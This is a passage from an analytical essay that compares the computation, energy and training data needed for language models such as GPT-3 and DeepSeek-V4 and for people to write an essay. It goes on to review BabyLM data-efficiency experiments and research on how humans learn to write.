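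Newman doubted that models would learn to talk themselves through a complex task, and thought it would probably take training specific to the task. He was right about the training, at least in these two projects. But *LongWriter-Zero* suggests that a model can learn to plan in writing from rewards for the result, without trillions of recorded steps from human writers. Newman also asked how anyone would judge a million machine-written novels for this kind of training. Using another model as the judge makes it feasible, though the writing model can then learn only what that judge can recognise.

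A written outline also may not guide the essay. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) warns against treating the text a model produces before its answer as a record of its thinking. A model could write a sensible outline because outlines usually come first, and then make little use of it. The outline's influence is easier to check than that of a plan hidden in the network, because anyone can change a line of the outline and see whether the essay changes.

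## How much computation it takes to write an essay and to train the writer

Each outline or revision a model writes for itself adds tokens, and each token takes another forward pass. Even so, GPT-3 can write an essay with about as much computation as a human brain performs in half a second, by a mid-range estimate of the brain's computing speed. Training GPT-3 took about 700 million times as much, which is comparable to what a brain performs as a person grows up.

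### The running cost of an essay

At 2 FLOPs per parameter, GPT-3 uses about 350 billion FLOPs for each token, so a thousand-word essay of 1,300 tokens takes about 4.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs.

This sum leaves out the work of comparing each token with the earlier ones. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives a separate formula for that work: 2 × the number of layers × the length of the text × the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. GPT-3 has 96 layers and lists of 12,288 numbers, so at the end of the essay the comparisons add about 3 billion FLOPs per token, less than 1%. The sum also assumes that the software stores its results for earlier tokens instead of recomputing them, that the assignment is short, and that the first draft is the final one.

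Companies generally keep the sizes of their best-known commercial models secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek publishes them for its V4 models. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them, about 3%, for any one token, and only those count towards the computation needed to run it. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that its layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts. Some experts process every token, while in most layers the model selects the others by scoring how well they suit the token (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

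V4 models can answer directly or reason in writing first. The table assumes 5,000 tokens for any reasoning and 1,300 for every essay, though models divide text into tokens slightly differently.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Tokens written | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 1,300 | 4.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 1,300 | 3.4 × 10¹³ |
| V4-Flash with reasoning | 13 billion | 6,300 | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ |
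| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 1,300 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| V4-Pro with reasoning | 49 billion | 6,300 | 6.2 × 10¹⁴ |

V4-Pro can write an essay and planning nearly four times as long with about a third more computation than GPT-3 needs to write the essay alone.

Reading can easily take more computation than writing, because a model also has to process every token it reads. V4-Pro uses about 50 times as much computation to read a 50,000-word book as to write a thousand-word essay about it. Searching for something to say can take far more still. At V4-Pro's rate, the 130 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents produced while working on the Navier–Stokes equations would take 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, though OpenAI's model may well use more or fewer FLOPs per token.

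### What a brain spends in three hours

Nobody can count a brain's FLOPs directly, since neurons don't do arithmetic on decimal numbers. The best-known estimate is in Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how many FLOPs per second would be *enough* for a computer to do everything a brain can do, given the right software.

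His main method is to count signals between neurons. A brain has around 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 to 10,000 *synapses*, the junctions through which it receives signals from other neurons. That makes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. Each one receives an electrical pulse, or *spike*, about 0.1 to 1 times per second on average, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes cross synapses every second. In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, which a computer can imitate with one addition. This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second. To allow for learning and more complicated signals, Carlsmith raises the top of the range to 10¹⁷, or 100 FLOPs for each of the 10¹⁵ spikes.

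Every number in this calculation is uncertain. Recordings may overestimate how often neurons fire, because active cells are easier to find. Carlsmith gives most weight to an energy argument that an average of 1.8 spikes per neuron per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. A spike may also take more than one FLOP to simulate. One estimate he cites includes 40 FLOPs just to model how a spike's effect rises and fades over 20 milliseconds. If a simulation has to update every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives, it needs at least 10¹⁷ updates per second.

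Researchers disagree most about which details of the brain a simulation must include. Estimates range from 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second for a crude network of neurons to 10⁴³ for tracking single molecules. Hardly anyone thinks a computer has to track single molecules to write an essay, but neuroscientists can't yet test which simplifications are safe. They have had a wiring diagram of a 302-neuron worm since 1986, but in 2020 they still had no simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of conditions. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second is enough for a human brain, and put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

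Erdil (2024) gives a narrower range in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, assuming 100 trillion synapses that each fire 1 to 100 times per second. Counting each firing as roughly one FLOP gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. The upper firing rate looks too high given the energy argument, but the range is well within Carlsmith's.

By Erdil's range, a person who takes three hours to write an essay uses about 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs, which is 2,400 to 240,000 times as many as GPT-3 uses to write one. By Carlsmith's range, the ratio could be anywhere from 240 to 2.4 million.

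The comparison is very weak evidence of how efficiently people write, because the estimate covers everything the brain does during that time, including controlling posture and processing the senses. It would be the same if the writer spent the three hours looking out of the window. It is also an estimate of how much computation would be enough, which may be more than necessary. Carlsmith compares it to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough to cross the river, but a better engineer might need far fewer.

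GPT-3's figure is also only an upper limit, but for the essay alone. Once someone has found the parameters, 4.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs are enough to write the kind of essay GPT-3 can write. Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that he expected the brain to do at least some tasks nearly as efficiently as possible while using most of its resources. Writing a passable school essay is apparently not one of them, unless the estimates for the brain are much too high. This supports Wolfram, but only on the computation needed to run a trained model.

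### Checking the figures for GPT-3

*Is Writing Computationally Easy?* responds to Wolfram with three figures about training: $4.6 million, 355 years and almost 500 billion words. The first two are correct as a hypothetical calculation, but the third is wrong.

During training, a model first does an ordinary forward pass, which takes 2 FLOPs per parameter for each token. A backward pass then calculates how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The total is 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, a rule researchers still use, as *ScAn-Bench* (2026) does for language models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that the model was trained on 300 billion tokens. Multiplying 6 FLOPs by GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens gives about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOPs,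 which matches the paper's figure.

Chuan Li estimated the time and cost of training GPT-3 in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a post on the website of Lambda, a company that rents out computing power. Li divided the training computation by 28 trillion FLOPs per second, the theoretical speed of one V100 graphics processor, the type OpenAI used, and got 355 years. At Lambda's price of 1.50 dollars an hour, that much computing would cost roughly 4.6 million dollars.

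OpenAI may have paid more or less than this. Li suggests that special circuits on the chip could have made training perhaps twice as fast, but real programs rarely reach a chip's theoretical speed. The 355 years also measures total computation, not serial depth, so ten thousand of the same chips working perfectly in parallel would finish in 13 days. The price depends on the market for chips in 2020. Newer chips have since made the same 3.1 × 10²³ FLOPs much cheaper, although writing hasn't become any easier.

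The blogger's figure of 500 billion words is too high. Brown and colleagues collected 499 billion *tokens* of text and used only part of it. They trained the model on less than half of the largest collection, a filtered copy of much of the web, but went through Wikipedia more than three times. At 1,300 tokens per thousand words, the 300 billion training tokens come to about 230 billion words. Without the repetitions, the total is about 180 billion words, little more than a third of the blogger's figure.

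### How training has grown

The first three rows of the next table use figures from Brown and colleagues. BERT-Large and T5-11B are earlier networks from Google. The computation figure for V4-Pro comes from applying the rule of 6 to the more than 32 trillion tokens of pretraining that DeepSeek reports.

| Model | Year | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
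| BERT-Large | 2018 | 355 million | 250 billion | 5.3 × 10²⁰ |
| T5-11B | 2019 | 5.5 billion | 1 trillion | 3.3 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 49 billion | over 32 trillion | over 9.4 × 10²⁴ |

Training computation grew almost 600-fold in the two years before GPT-3. V4-Pro took only about 30 times as much as GPT-3, but this probably understates the growth since then, because DeepSeek designed V4 for efficiency and other companies' largest training runs have probably used considerably more. The figure for V4-Pro also excludes everything after pretraining, when DeepSeek trained specialist versions for different subjects and then combined what they had learned in one model.

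Estimates in dollars vary even more with what they include. *Report on frontier model training* puts the cost of renting the hardware for GPT-4's final training run at about 60 million dollars, but the model's total cost at about 500 million. The larger figure is closer to what a company must invest to produce such a model, while the smaller is closer to the cost of learning the task once the company knows how to train the network.

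A person's training can also be measured in FLOPs. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so Erdil estimates that a brain uses 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOPs by the age of 30. GPT-3's training is near the bottom of this range and V4-Pro's is near the top. The blogger's own 14 years of learning to write took between 4 × 10²² and 4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, with GPT-3 roughly in the middle. If these estimates are anywhere near right, the blogger's two objections, that the machine needed vast computation and that people need years of practice, refer to similar amounts of computation.

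The match is partly luck. Carlsmith's wider range would put the 30-year figure anywhere between 10²² and 10²⁶, and companies set their training budgets based on what they can afford. The comparison also leaves out data, and the model used far more text than any person could read. Neither figure includes what evolution contributed to the brain. Erdil infers that brains must use better learning methods than current models do, since brains achieve more with similar computation and much less data.

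### Spreading the training over use

Brown and colleagues suggest judging a large model's efficiency over its whole lifetime, with the cost of training spread over everything it is used for. For essays, the calculation is easy. Training costs three times as much per token as running, so the parameter count cancels out, and the number of essays that cost as much as the training is

3 × (tokens in training) ÷ (tokens per essay).

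GPT-3 would have to write about 690 million essays before its training computation, divided equally among them, fell to the amount needed to generate one essay. If it had written only one essay, that essay would have required 3.1 × 10²³ FLOPs, including training. Spread over a million essays, training adds 3.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs to each, almost 700 times the computation needed to generate the text.

After far fewer essays, the model has used less computation in total than people would have. If we ignore the computation people use to learn, GPT-3 reaches that point after about 290,000 essays at the low end of Erdil's range and 2,900 at the high end. Including the computation people use while growing up raises the human figure a great deal. For someone who writes a thousand essays in a lifetime, those 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOPs come to 10²⁰ to 10²² per essay.

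Much of this advantage arises because a company can copy one trained network onto thousands of machines, whereas each person has to learn to write separately. The training computation per essay therefore depends on how many people want essays, which is unrelated to how hard essays are to write.

By the same formula, training V4-Pro took as much computation as writing about 74 billion essays, over a hundred times the figure for GPT-3. If V4-Pro reasons for 5,000 tokens before each essay, the number falls to 15 billion. DeepSeek trained a network that uses fewer parameters per token than GPT-3 on far more text. Each essay takes less computation partly because DeepSeek used more in training, which makes sense for a company that expects people to use the model heavily.

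A high ratio of training computation to running computation doesn't show that writing is especially difficult. Carlsmith mentions an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOPs to classify a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. GPT-3's ratio for an essay is close to that, although people find it far easier to say what is in a picture than to write an essay.

### Whether essays should bear the whole cost

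A model couldn't write an essay without training, but the same training also gives it all its other abilities. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on more than two dozen sets of tasks without changing its parameters. It translated between languages, unscrambled words, did arithmetic with three-digit numbers and, after a few examples, answered 71% of the questions in a trivia test. If we count all 3.1 × 10²³ FLOPs of its training towards essays, we should also count the same number towards each of these tasks, and the total would be many times the computation OpenAI used.

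Dividing the training computation among the tasks doesn't work either. If we divide it equally, each task's share depends on how we count tasks, for example whether translating from French and translating from German are one task or two. If we divide it by how often each task is used, the share for essays rises whenever students ask for more of them, even though essays are no harder to learn.

Two narrower questions have definite answers, at least in principle. The first is how much *extra* training a model needs to write essays once it has been trained for everything else. The answer is probably very little, judging by how few bytes Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed to bring out a pretrained model's other abilities. The second is the least computation needed to train a model that only has to write school essays.

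The minimum computation needed to train a model to write essays is the better measure of how hard essay writing is to learn, but nobody knows what it is. If GPT-3's essays are good enough, it is at most about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOPs, the amount used to train GPT-3. It could be much lower, because a model doesn't need to know Python or the rules of cricket to write a school essay. But assigned topics vary so widely that a model trained only for essays would still need most of ordinary English and a fair amount of general knowledge, so the reduction might be modest. Better training methods could also reduce the computation needed for the same task.

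The human figure has the same problem, because the computation a brain does during childhood also goes into learning to walk, talk, recognise people and stay out of trouble. It would be absurd to attribute all of it to essay writing, but a count limited to English lessons would leave out nearly everything that makes an essay possible.

### Energy

Comparing energy use avoids the need to convert spikes into FLOPs. Brown and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 uses on the order of 0.4 kilowatt-hours to generate 100 pages, or 4 watt-hours per page. A thousand-word essay fills two to four pages, depending on the spacing, so it takes 8 to 16 watt-hours. Carlsmith cites 20 watts for the brain, so a person who writes for three hours uses 60 watt-hours. That is only about four to eight times as much energy as the model uses, although the person's estimated computation is at least thousands of times greater.

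The gap shrinks because brains seem to be far more energy-efficient. If a brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOPs per second, it gets at least 300 times as many FLOPs per unit of energy as GPT-3 did. GPT-3's figure is also a rough one from 2020, and chips are often idle much of the time until data arrives from memory.

The result depends heavily on what we count. A whole body at rest uses roughly 100 watts, so counting it would raise the human figure to 300 watt-hours. If the person types on a laptop that draws 30 watts, the laptop uses 90 watt-hours, more than the brain. For the model, the estimate from Brown and colleagues covers generating the text but not training. If training took as much energy per FLOP as generating text does, it would use at least 5 gigawatt-hours, though the real figure is probably lower because chips work more efficiently when they process long passages in parallel. A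 fair comparison would also include any drafts the user rejects and the time someone spends checking the text.

The comparison depends even more on whether we count energy the person would have used anyway. People's bodies and brains use energy even when a machine writes their essays, and hard thinking probably adds very little to what a brain uses at rest. If we count only the additional energy, a person writing with a pencil uses almost none, and the model uses more.

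## How much text a learner needs in training experiments

If Erdil's estimates are right, training GPT-3 took about as much computation as a brain performs while a person grows up. But GPT-3 was trained on thousands of times as many words as a person encounters in that time. People have much higher *sample efficiency* than language models, meaning they need far less data to reach a given level of skill. To study this gap, researchers train small models on about as many words as a child encounters. These models learn a good deal of English grammar, but nobody has shown that one can write a decent essay.

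### The size of the gap

Researchers in this field usually take their estimate of how many words children hear from a 2017 study by Gilkerson and others. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites it for a range of 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. *BabyBabelLM* (Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues, 2025) puts the total from infancy to maturity at under 100 million words and the training text of current large models at over 10 trillion, which is at least 100,000 times as much. GPT-3 was trained on 230 billion words, about 2,300 times the child's 100 million, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 32 trillion tokens, or roughly 25 trillion words, which is about 250,000 times the child's total.

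Reading adds to the human total, but not enough to change the conclusion. At 250 words a minute, an hour of reading a day adds up to about 5.5 million words a year. A bookish 20-year-old may therefore have encountered 100 to 200 million words in all.

A learner that gets only text and inherits nothing from evolution may need trillions of words to learn to write, even though people write essays after one or two hundred million. Or current training methods may waste most of the information in a text. Models may also need more text because they learn far more than any child does, including dozens of languages, programming and much of an encyclopedia. One way to tell these explanations apart is to train a model on only as many words as a child encounters and see what it fails to learn.

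### The BabyLM Challenge

The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly competition, first held in 2023, to train the best model on a limited number of words, 100 million in the Strict track and 10 million in Strict-Small. Entrants can choose their own texts or use the organisers' collection. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) lists the sources of the 100-million-word version of that collection. Recorded conversations with children supply 29 million words, children's stories 26 million, film subtitles 20 million and a simplified Wikipedia 15 million. Most of the rest is conversation between adults.

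A model may go through the text more than once. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), which describes an entry in this year's round, distinguishes the size of the collection from *exposure*, the number of words a model reads, counting every repetition. Since 2025, the organisers have capped exposure at 1 billion words in Strict and 100 million in Strict-Small, usually ten passes through the text. In *BabyLM Turns 4*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) explain that scores in 2024 had risen with computation, which favoured rich research groups. They also consider hundreds of repetitions implausible for a child. Even ten passes give a model more repetition than a child gets, since children hear most sentences once.

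The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Other tests cover everyday knowledge, simple questions about a passage and keeping track of which objects are in which box. Some measure how well a model's probabilities match human reading times. None of these tests involves writing an essay. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists much the same tests for the 2026 round.

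In a review from September 2026, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, collected BLiMP scores from several studies:

| Model | Training task | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Predict the next token | 66% | 75% |
| MiniBERTa | Fill in hidden tokens | 73% | 80% |
| ELC-BERT (2023 winner) | Fill in hidden tokens | 80% | 85% |
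| GPT-BERT (2024 winner) | Both | 71% or 81% | 86% |

The review reports 81% for GPT-BERT at 10 million words in its text but 71% in its table. Individual people agree with the accepted answers a little under 90% of the time, and their majority vote agrees 96% of the time. Charpentier and colleagues found that some entries in the 2025 round did about as well on this test as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, although such models train on trillions of tokens. On the question-answering tests, every entry did worse than both Llama and people.

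A neural network can learn much of common grammar from 10 million words of text, with no other source of information, so it doesn't need trillions. MiniBERTa scored 59% after 1 million words, gained 14 points from the next 9 million, and gained only 7 from the 90 million after that.

### Getting more from the same words

Different models can score quite differently after training on the same text. In the 2025 round, the organisers trained GPT-2 and GPT-BERT on the same 100 million words. GPT-2 averaged 55.4 on the language tests, and GPT-BERT averaged 63.0. A GPT-BERT trained on only 10 million words scored 57.3, which still beat the GPT-2 trained on ten times as much text. This suggests that ordinary training wastes a lot of data. But the organisers describe their GPT-2 as a "naive" baseline, and a better-tuned version would probably have narrowed the gap.

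Progress also seems to have stalled at 100 million words. The 2025 winner on the language tests was trained to restore text after varying amounts of it had been hidden, a method called diffusion. It scored 58.4, below GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner. With 10 million words, the winner scored 58.3, a point above GPT-BERT. Its training hid the hardest tokens to predict more often than the rest.

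Imitating how children learn has mostly not helped. Many teams tried *curriculum learning*, which orders texts from easy to hard, but it brought no consistent gain. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which covers the first round, mentions one success with this method and attributes the most consistent gains to network design, training objectives, cleaner text and better settings.

Forgetting is an exception. To imitate people's poor memory for exact wording, Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, weakened a small GPT-2's access to earlier tokens according to their distance. They multiplied the attention paid to a token *d* places back by

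1 − ((*d* − *E* + 1) / (*n* − *E*))^(1/(*e*α)),

where *n* is the length of the context, *e* is about 2.718, α sets how steeply memory fades, and the most recent *E* tokens keep their full weight. If *n* is 256, *E* is 5 and α is 2, the first token outside this buffer keeps 64% of its weight, and one a hundred places further back keeps about 15%.

Forgetting made the model worse without the buffer, but with a buffer of three to seven tokens it consistently improved both prediction and BLiMP scores across training runs with different random starting points. However, the models with forgetting were worse at predicting how long people take to read each word. Giving a model a human limitation can therefore help it learn more from the same text without making it process language more like a person.

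The content of the text matters too. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese version of the competition with a limit of 102 million words. The overall winner's training text included 6.8 million words of facts about how Chinese characters sound and which parts they consist of. It scored 91.6% on questions about characters, while Qwen3-0.6B, a model trained on a very large general corpus, scored 61.2%. The winner had learned something general about sounds, since it also did well on pairs of characters that its facts didn't cover. On the structure of characters, it depended much more on having seen the particular fact. The added facts were close to what the questions tested, but the result shows that a learner can manage with much less text if the text states the relevant information.

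### What the extra words might be for

Models learn grammar and knowledge at different rates. On the BabyLM test of everyday knowledge, even models trained on 100 million words scored only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. If models learn grammar early and facts slowly, much of a large model's training text probably goes towards learning facts. This fits the idea that models need more text than children do because they learn more.

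It can't be the whole explanation, because children know a lot about the everyday world after hearing no more words than these models read. Learning more also doesn't always require proportionally more text. *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM* trained GPT-2 models on 100-million-word datasets in either one language or two. The bilingual models did about as well as the monolingual ones in one language and also did well in the second. The texts were artificial or machine-translated, so the experiment was more controlled than a bilingual childhood.

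Most of this evidence is about English. Jumelet and colleagues collected child-appropriate text in 45 languages, but they could gather the equivalent of 100 million English words for only nine, partly by adding film subtitles. For 21 languages they had about 1 million.

### Infants and harder grammar

BLiMP covers mostly common constructions, and models do worse on rarer ones. To turn "The dog that is barking can swim" into a question, a speaker has to move the main verb's auxiliary, "can". Moving the first auxiliary instead gives the ungrammatical "Is the dog that barking can swim?" In one experiment that Bazin and colleagues review, researchers trained models on about 10 million words of conversations with children and then on questions that fitted both rules. When the rules gave different results, the transformer preferred the correct question only 26% of the time, and an older kind of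 recurrent network 15%.

More text of the same kind may not fix this. On a set of such harder constructions, GPT-2 scored 65% after 10 million words and 69% after 50 million. Bazin and colleagues cite research that children handle syntax like adults by the age of five, after about 50 million words. At 2 to 7 million words a year, children would have encountered only 10 to 35 million by that age, and the models would compare even less well with them.

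Linguists have long debated whether children hear enough to work out the grammar of their language, or must be born with constraints specific to language. Some researchers think language models have settled the debate by learning grammar without such constraints. Bazin and colleagues reply that models trained on realistic amounts of text don't reach the human level, so they can't prove the constraints are unnecessary, though their failures don't prove the constraints are necessary either. The competition's organisers are more positive in Wilcox (2025). They conclude that models can learn "robust linguistic generalizations" from a human-sized dataset, though not yet in a way that people plausibly do. The two assessments differ partly because BLiMP is less demanding than the tests of harder constructions.

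Bazin and colleagues also found that child-directed speech makes no consistent difference. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored 61% on BLiMP whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. On the harder constructions, however, training on 10 million words from a mostly spoken collection gave a score of 65%, compared with 49% for Wikipedia. They infer that infants and language models learn differently, because a realistic model of an infant should benefit from realistic input. That seems likely, though most of the direct comparisons used GPT-2, the weakest model in the table.

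*Filling in the Mechanisms* (Desai and Nair, 2026) has the same limitation. It studied sentences such as "What did the student read?", where "what" stands for the missing object of "read". Desai and Nair intervened inside a GPT-2 model at different stages of training and found signs of a mechanism shared between such questions and a rarer construction. But the model needed far more text than children, who seem sensitive to this kind of relation at 18 months, after perhaps 3 to 10 million words. Desai and Nair conclude that learners need built-in biases specific to language. One inefficient network is weak evidence for that, since a better general learner might need less text.

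These failures matter more for theories of how infants learn language than for writing essays, because a writer who is unsure how to form a complicated question can write a simpler sentence.

### From grammar to essays

Choosing the better of two sentences is also much easier than producing either. Models trained only to fill in hidden tokens beat GPT-2 on grammar, but they aren't designed to write a text from beginning to end. GPT-BERT, which has the highest score at 100 million words, also learned to predict the next token, so it can write.

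An essay writer also has to respond to an assignment. Charpentier and colleagues tried replacing some tests that require fine-tuning with simple prompts, but found that models trained on so little text can't reliably learn a task from a prompt. They cite earlier work in which the attention heads needed for this developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The limit of 1 billion words allows about 1.3 billion tokens, including repetitions. Further training on instructions might help. One of the 2025 prize-winners used it, but won for resembling human readers and learners.

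Writers also have to judge what their readers need to know. Another study in the 2025 round, by Askari and others, tested whether models recognise when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation, for example by giving too little information. Models trained on 100 million words did better than those trained on 10 million, but all of them did worse than children and had the most trouble recognising when a speaker broke the rule about how much to say.

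The entry closest to writing trained a small model to complete stories, using a Llama model to rate each continuation for coherence, readability and creativity. With under a million words of this interaction, the small model got better at narrative cohesion and at keeping track of objects. Charpentier and colleagues compare these gains to those of a model trained on 100 million words, but the smaller count leaves out the text Llama was trained on. The entry's overall score was 37.6, barely above the 37.3 of the organisers' interactive baseline.

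For TinyStories, a 2023 project, Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li also relied on larger models, which wrote a large collection of short stories in the vocabulary of a small child. They then trained much smaller models on the stories. Some with fewer than 10 million parameters could write coherent stories of several paragraphs. So coherence over a page doesn't require a big network if the words and plots are simple enough. The result is weaker evidence of how much ordinary text a learner needs. Jumelet and colleagues left such collections out of their data because artificial text is more uniform than what children hear and has fewer rare words and constructions.

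GPT-3 puts an upper limit on the text needed to learn to write a passable school essay, at about 180 billion words, not counting repeats. The BabyLM experiments don't establish a smaller limit, because none of them set out to train an essay writer. The amount needed with current methods is therefore uncertain by a factor of more than a thousand. Judging by the test results, learning about the topic and the reader would probably take more text than learning grammar.

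The evidence is weaker still for expert prose, because none of these experiments measured how the quality of a long, demanding piece of writing changes with the amount of training text. Fine-tuning a model on an author's books takes little text, but the model has already been trained on an enormous amount.

### What children get besides words

Counting words may greatly understate what a child learns from. Children also see what people are talking about, handle it, ask for it and find out whether they have been understood. Suppose a child's eyes send the brain about a megabyte per second, a rough but common order-of-magnitude estimate. That adds up to about 190 trillion bytes by the age of 12, at 12 waking hours a day, while 100 million words of text take up only 600 million bytes. V4-Pro's training text is 130 trillion bytes, at about four bytes per token, so by this count the child has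 the larger dataset.

Blind children miss nearly all of those bytes, yet they learn to speak fluently, and many write well. Other people have become writers without much ability to act on the world. The Irish author Christopher Nolan, who had severe cerebral palsy from birth and couldn't speak, typed with a stick attached to his forehead and won a major British book prize in 1987. Bazin and colleagues mention a study of the Tsimane, a people of farmers and foragers in Bolivia, whose children rarely hear speech directed at them but still learn the language.

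These cases show that no single channel is essential and that the number of bytes is a poor measure of useful data. They don't show that words alone would be enough, because each of these learners had other ways to connect words with the world. Helen Keller, for example, lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and later wrote several books, but she had touch and a private teacher. The most useful information might be a very small part of the total, such as a parent naming the thing a child is holding.

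Training on images as well as text hasn't helped much so far. In 2024 the BabyLM organisers released a collection of text and pictures, described in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), but no entry that used it beat the organisers' baselines. The only such entry in 2025 didn't either, and the organisers dropped the separate track for 2026. However, captioned photographs are a poor substitute for a child's experience, and Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that the form in which they supplied the images may have held the models back.

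Models trained with feedback from a teacher haven't beaten the best text-only models overall, but the feedback seems to improve particular skills. In a 2025 study by Padovani and others, a small model was trained on pairs of better and worse replies from conversations between children and carers. It got better at choosing replies that suited the conversation, but its scores on grammar and everyday knowledge stayed the same. If this holds more widely, counting the words people are exposed to understates how much training they get, most of all in fitting their writing to a reader.

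## What evolution and schooling show about the difficulty of writing

Children learn to talk without lessons, but hardly anyone learns to write that way. Every society has speech, while writing is only about 5,000 years old, and most people who ever lived never learned it. Yet Wolfram lists essays among the things people can "readily do". These facts count against his description, but they may be weak evidence about machines, because a task that is hard for a brain can be easy for a computer.

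### How people learn to write

By the age of five, children normally know several thousand words and speak in grammatical sentences. Kellogg (2008), in *Training writing skills*, contrasts this with literacy, which he calls a purely cultural achievement, and compares learning to write with learning chess or the violin. He describes three stages:

- In *knowledge-telling*, children think of something to say and write it down. They have trouble seeing what their text literally says, as opposed to what they meant.
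- In *knowledge-transforming*, writers reread their text, notice where it differs from what they meant, and sometimes change their ideas as a result.
- In *knowledge-crafting*, writers also keep in mind how a reader will interpret the text, and revise it accordingly.

Children take about ten years, until the age of 14 to 16, to master handwriting, spelling and the first stage. The second stage takes roughly another decade. Kellogg says his account of the third stage is more speculative, but he thinks it takes several more years and that most college-educated people never reach it. In one study, nearly all the poets had been reading and writing poetry for at least ten years before they wrote the earliest of their works included in a standard anthology.

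The stages are easiest to see in how people revise. In a 1980 study, professional writers restructured whole drafts, while first-year college students mostly replaced words. In a later study, eight minutes of instruction on revising the whole text helped college students with a second draft, which suggests that the students in the first study probably knew more about revising than they used.

Kellogg's explanation is *working memory*, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind and work on at once. Writers need it to plan, form sentences and check them while remembering what they mean, what they have written and how a reader will probably interpret it. In a 1967 experiment, people tried to write something interesting while repeatedly deciding which foot to press a pedal with. As the decisions came faster, their sentences became shorter and then ungrammatical. Eventually they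 could only repeat a single word, and then a single letter.

A language model doesn't have most of these problems. It doesn't form letters by hand, and it has access to the exact wording of everything it has written as it produces each token. So the years of schooling partly reflect limits of the human brain rather than the computation an essay requires. Students also spend those years learning about the subject and about readers, which a model has to learn too.

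### How well school leavers write

*The Nation's Report Card* (2012), from the US National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), gives the results of a writing test that 28,100 twelfth-graders took in 2011. Only 3% reached the Advanced level. Another 24% were Proficient, meaning they could clearly accomplish the purpose of their writing. 52% were at Basic, which means partial mastery of the necessary skills, and 21% were below that. If "Proficient" is close to what Wolfram means by a passable essay, most American twelfth-graders couldn't readily write one.

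The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Writing Proficiency* points out that the results would probably have been worse if the test had included people who had dropped out. These are still the latest results. NCES tested younger pupils in 2017 but withheld the scores because it couldn't tell whether eighth-graders had become worse at writing or had trouble with the tablets. The current schedule, which runs to 2033, includes no writing test.

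Australia has more recent figures, though for younger pupils. According to ACARA's *Latest NAPLAN data shows improvements in national numeracy levels* (2026), 68.1% of girls and 52.0% of boys in Year 9, who are about 15, met or exceeded the expected standard in writing. A technical fault disrupted the test for some of them. Among all Year 9 pupils, 62.0% met or exceeded the standard in reading and 65.3% in numeracy, so writing wasn't far behind.

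These percentages show that pupils of the same age differ a great deal in how well they write, even after many years of lessons. We can't conclude from them that writing is harder than arithmetic, because they depend on where the testing authorities set the standard.

### Moravec's explanation

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests and at checkers but couldn't see or move as well as a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox and usually state it more broadly, as the claim that what is hard for people is easy for machines, and the reverse. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes Moravec's argument in the essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, which quotes it at length.

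In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) estimated that an average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic and a million times less capable at perception and movement. Two desk-sized computers at his university could play chess at the level of the world's top 100 players if someone typed in the moves, but a robot that found and moved the pieces was complicated and unreliable. In the nineteenth century, William Shanks spent several years calculating π to 707 decimal places and got everything after the 527th wrong. In 1989, a computer calculated more than a billion places in a few months.

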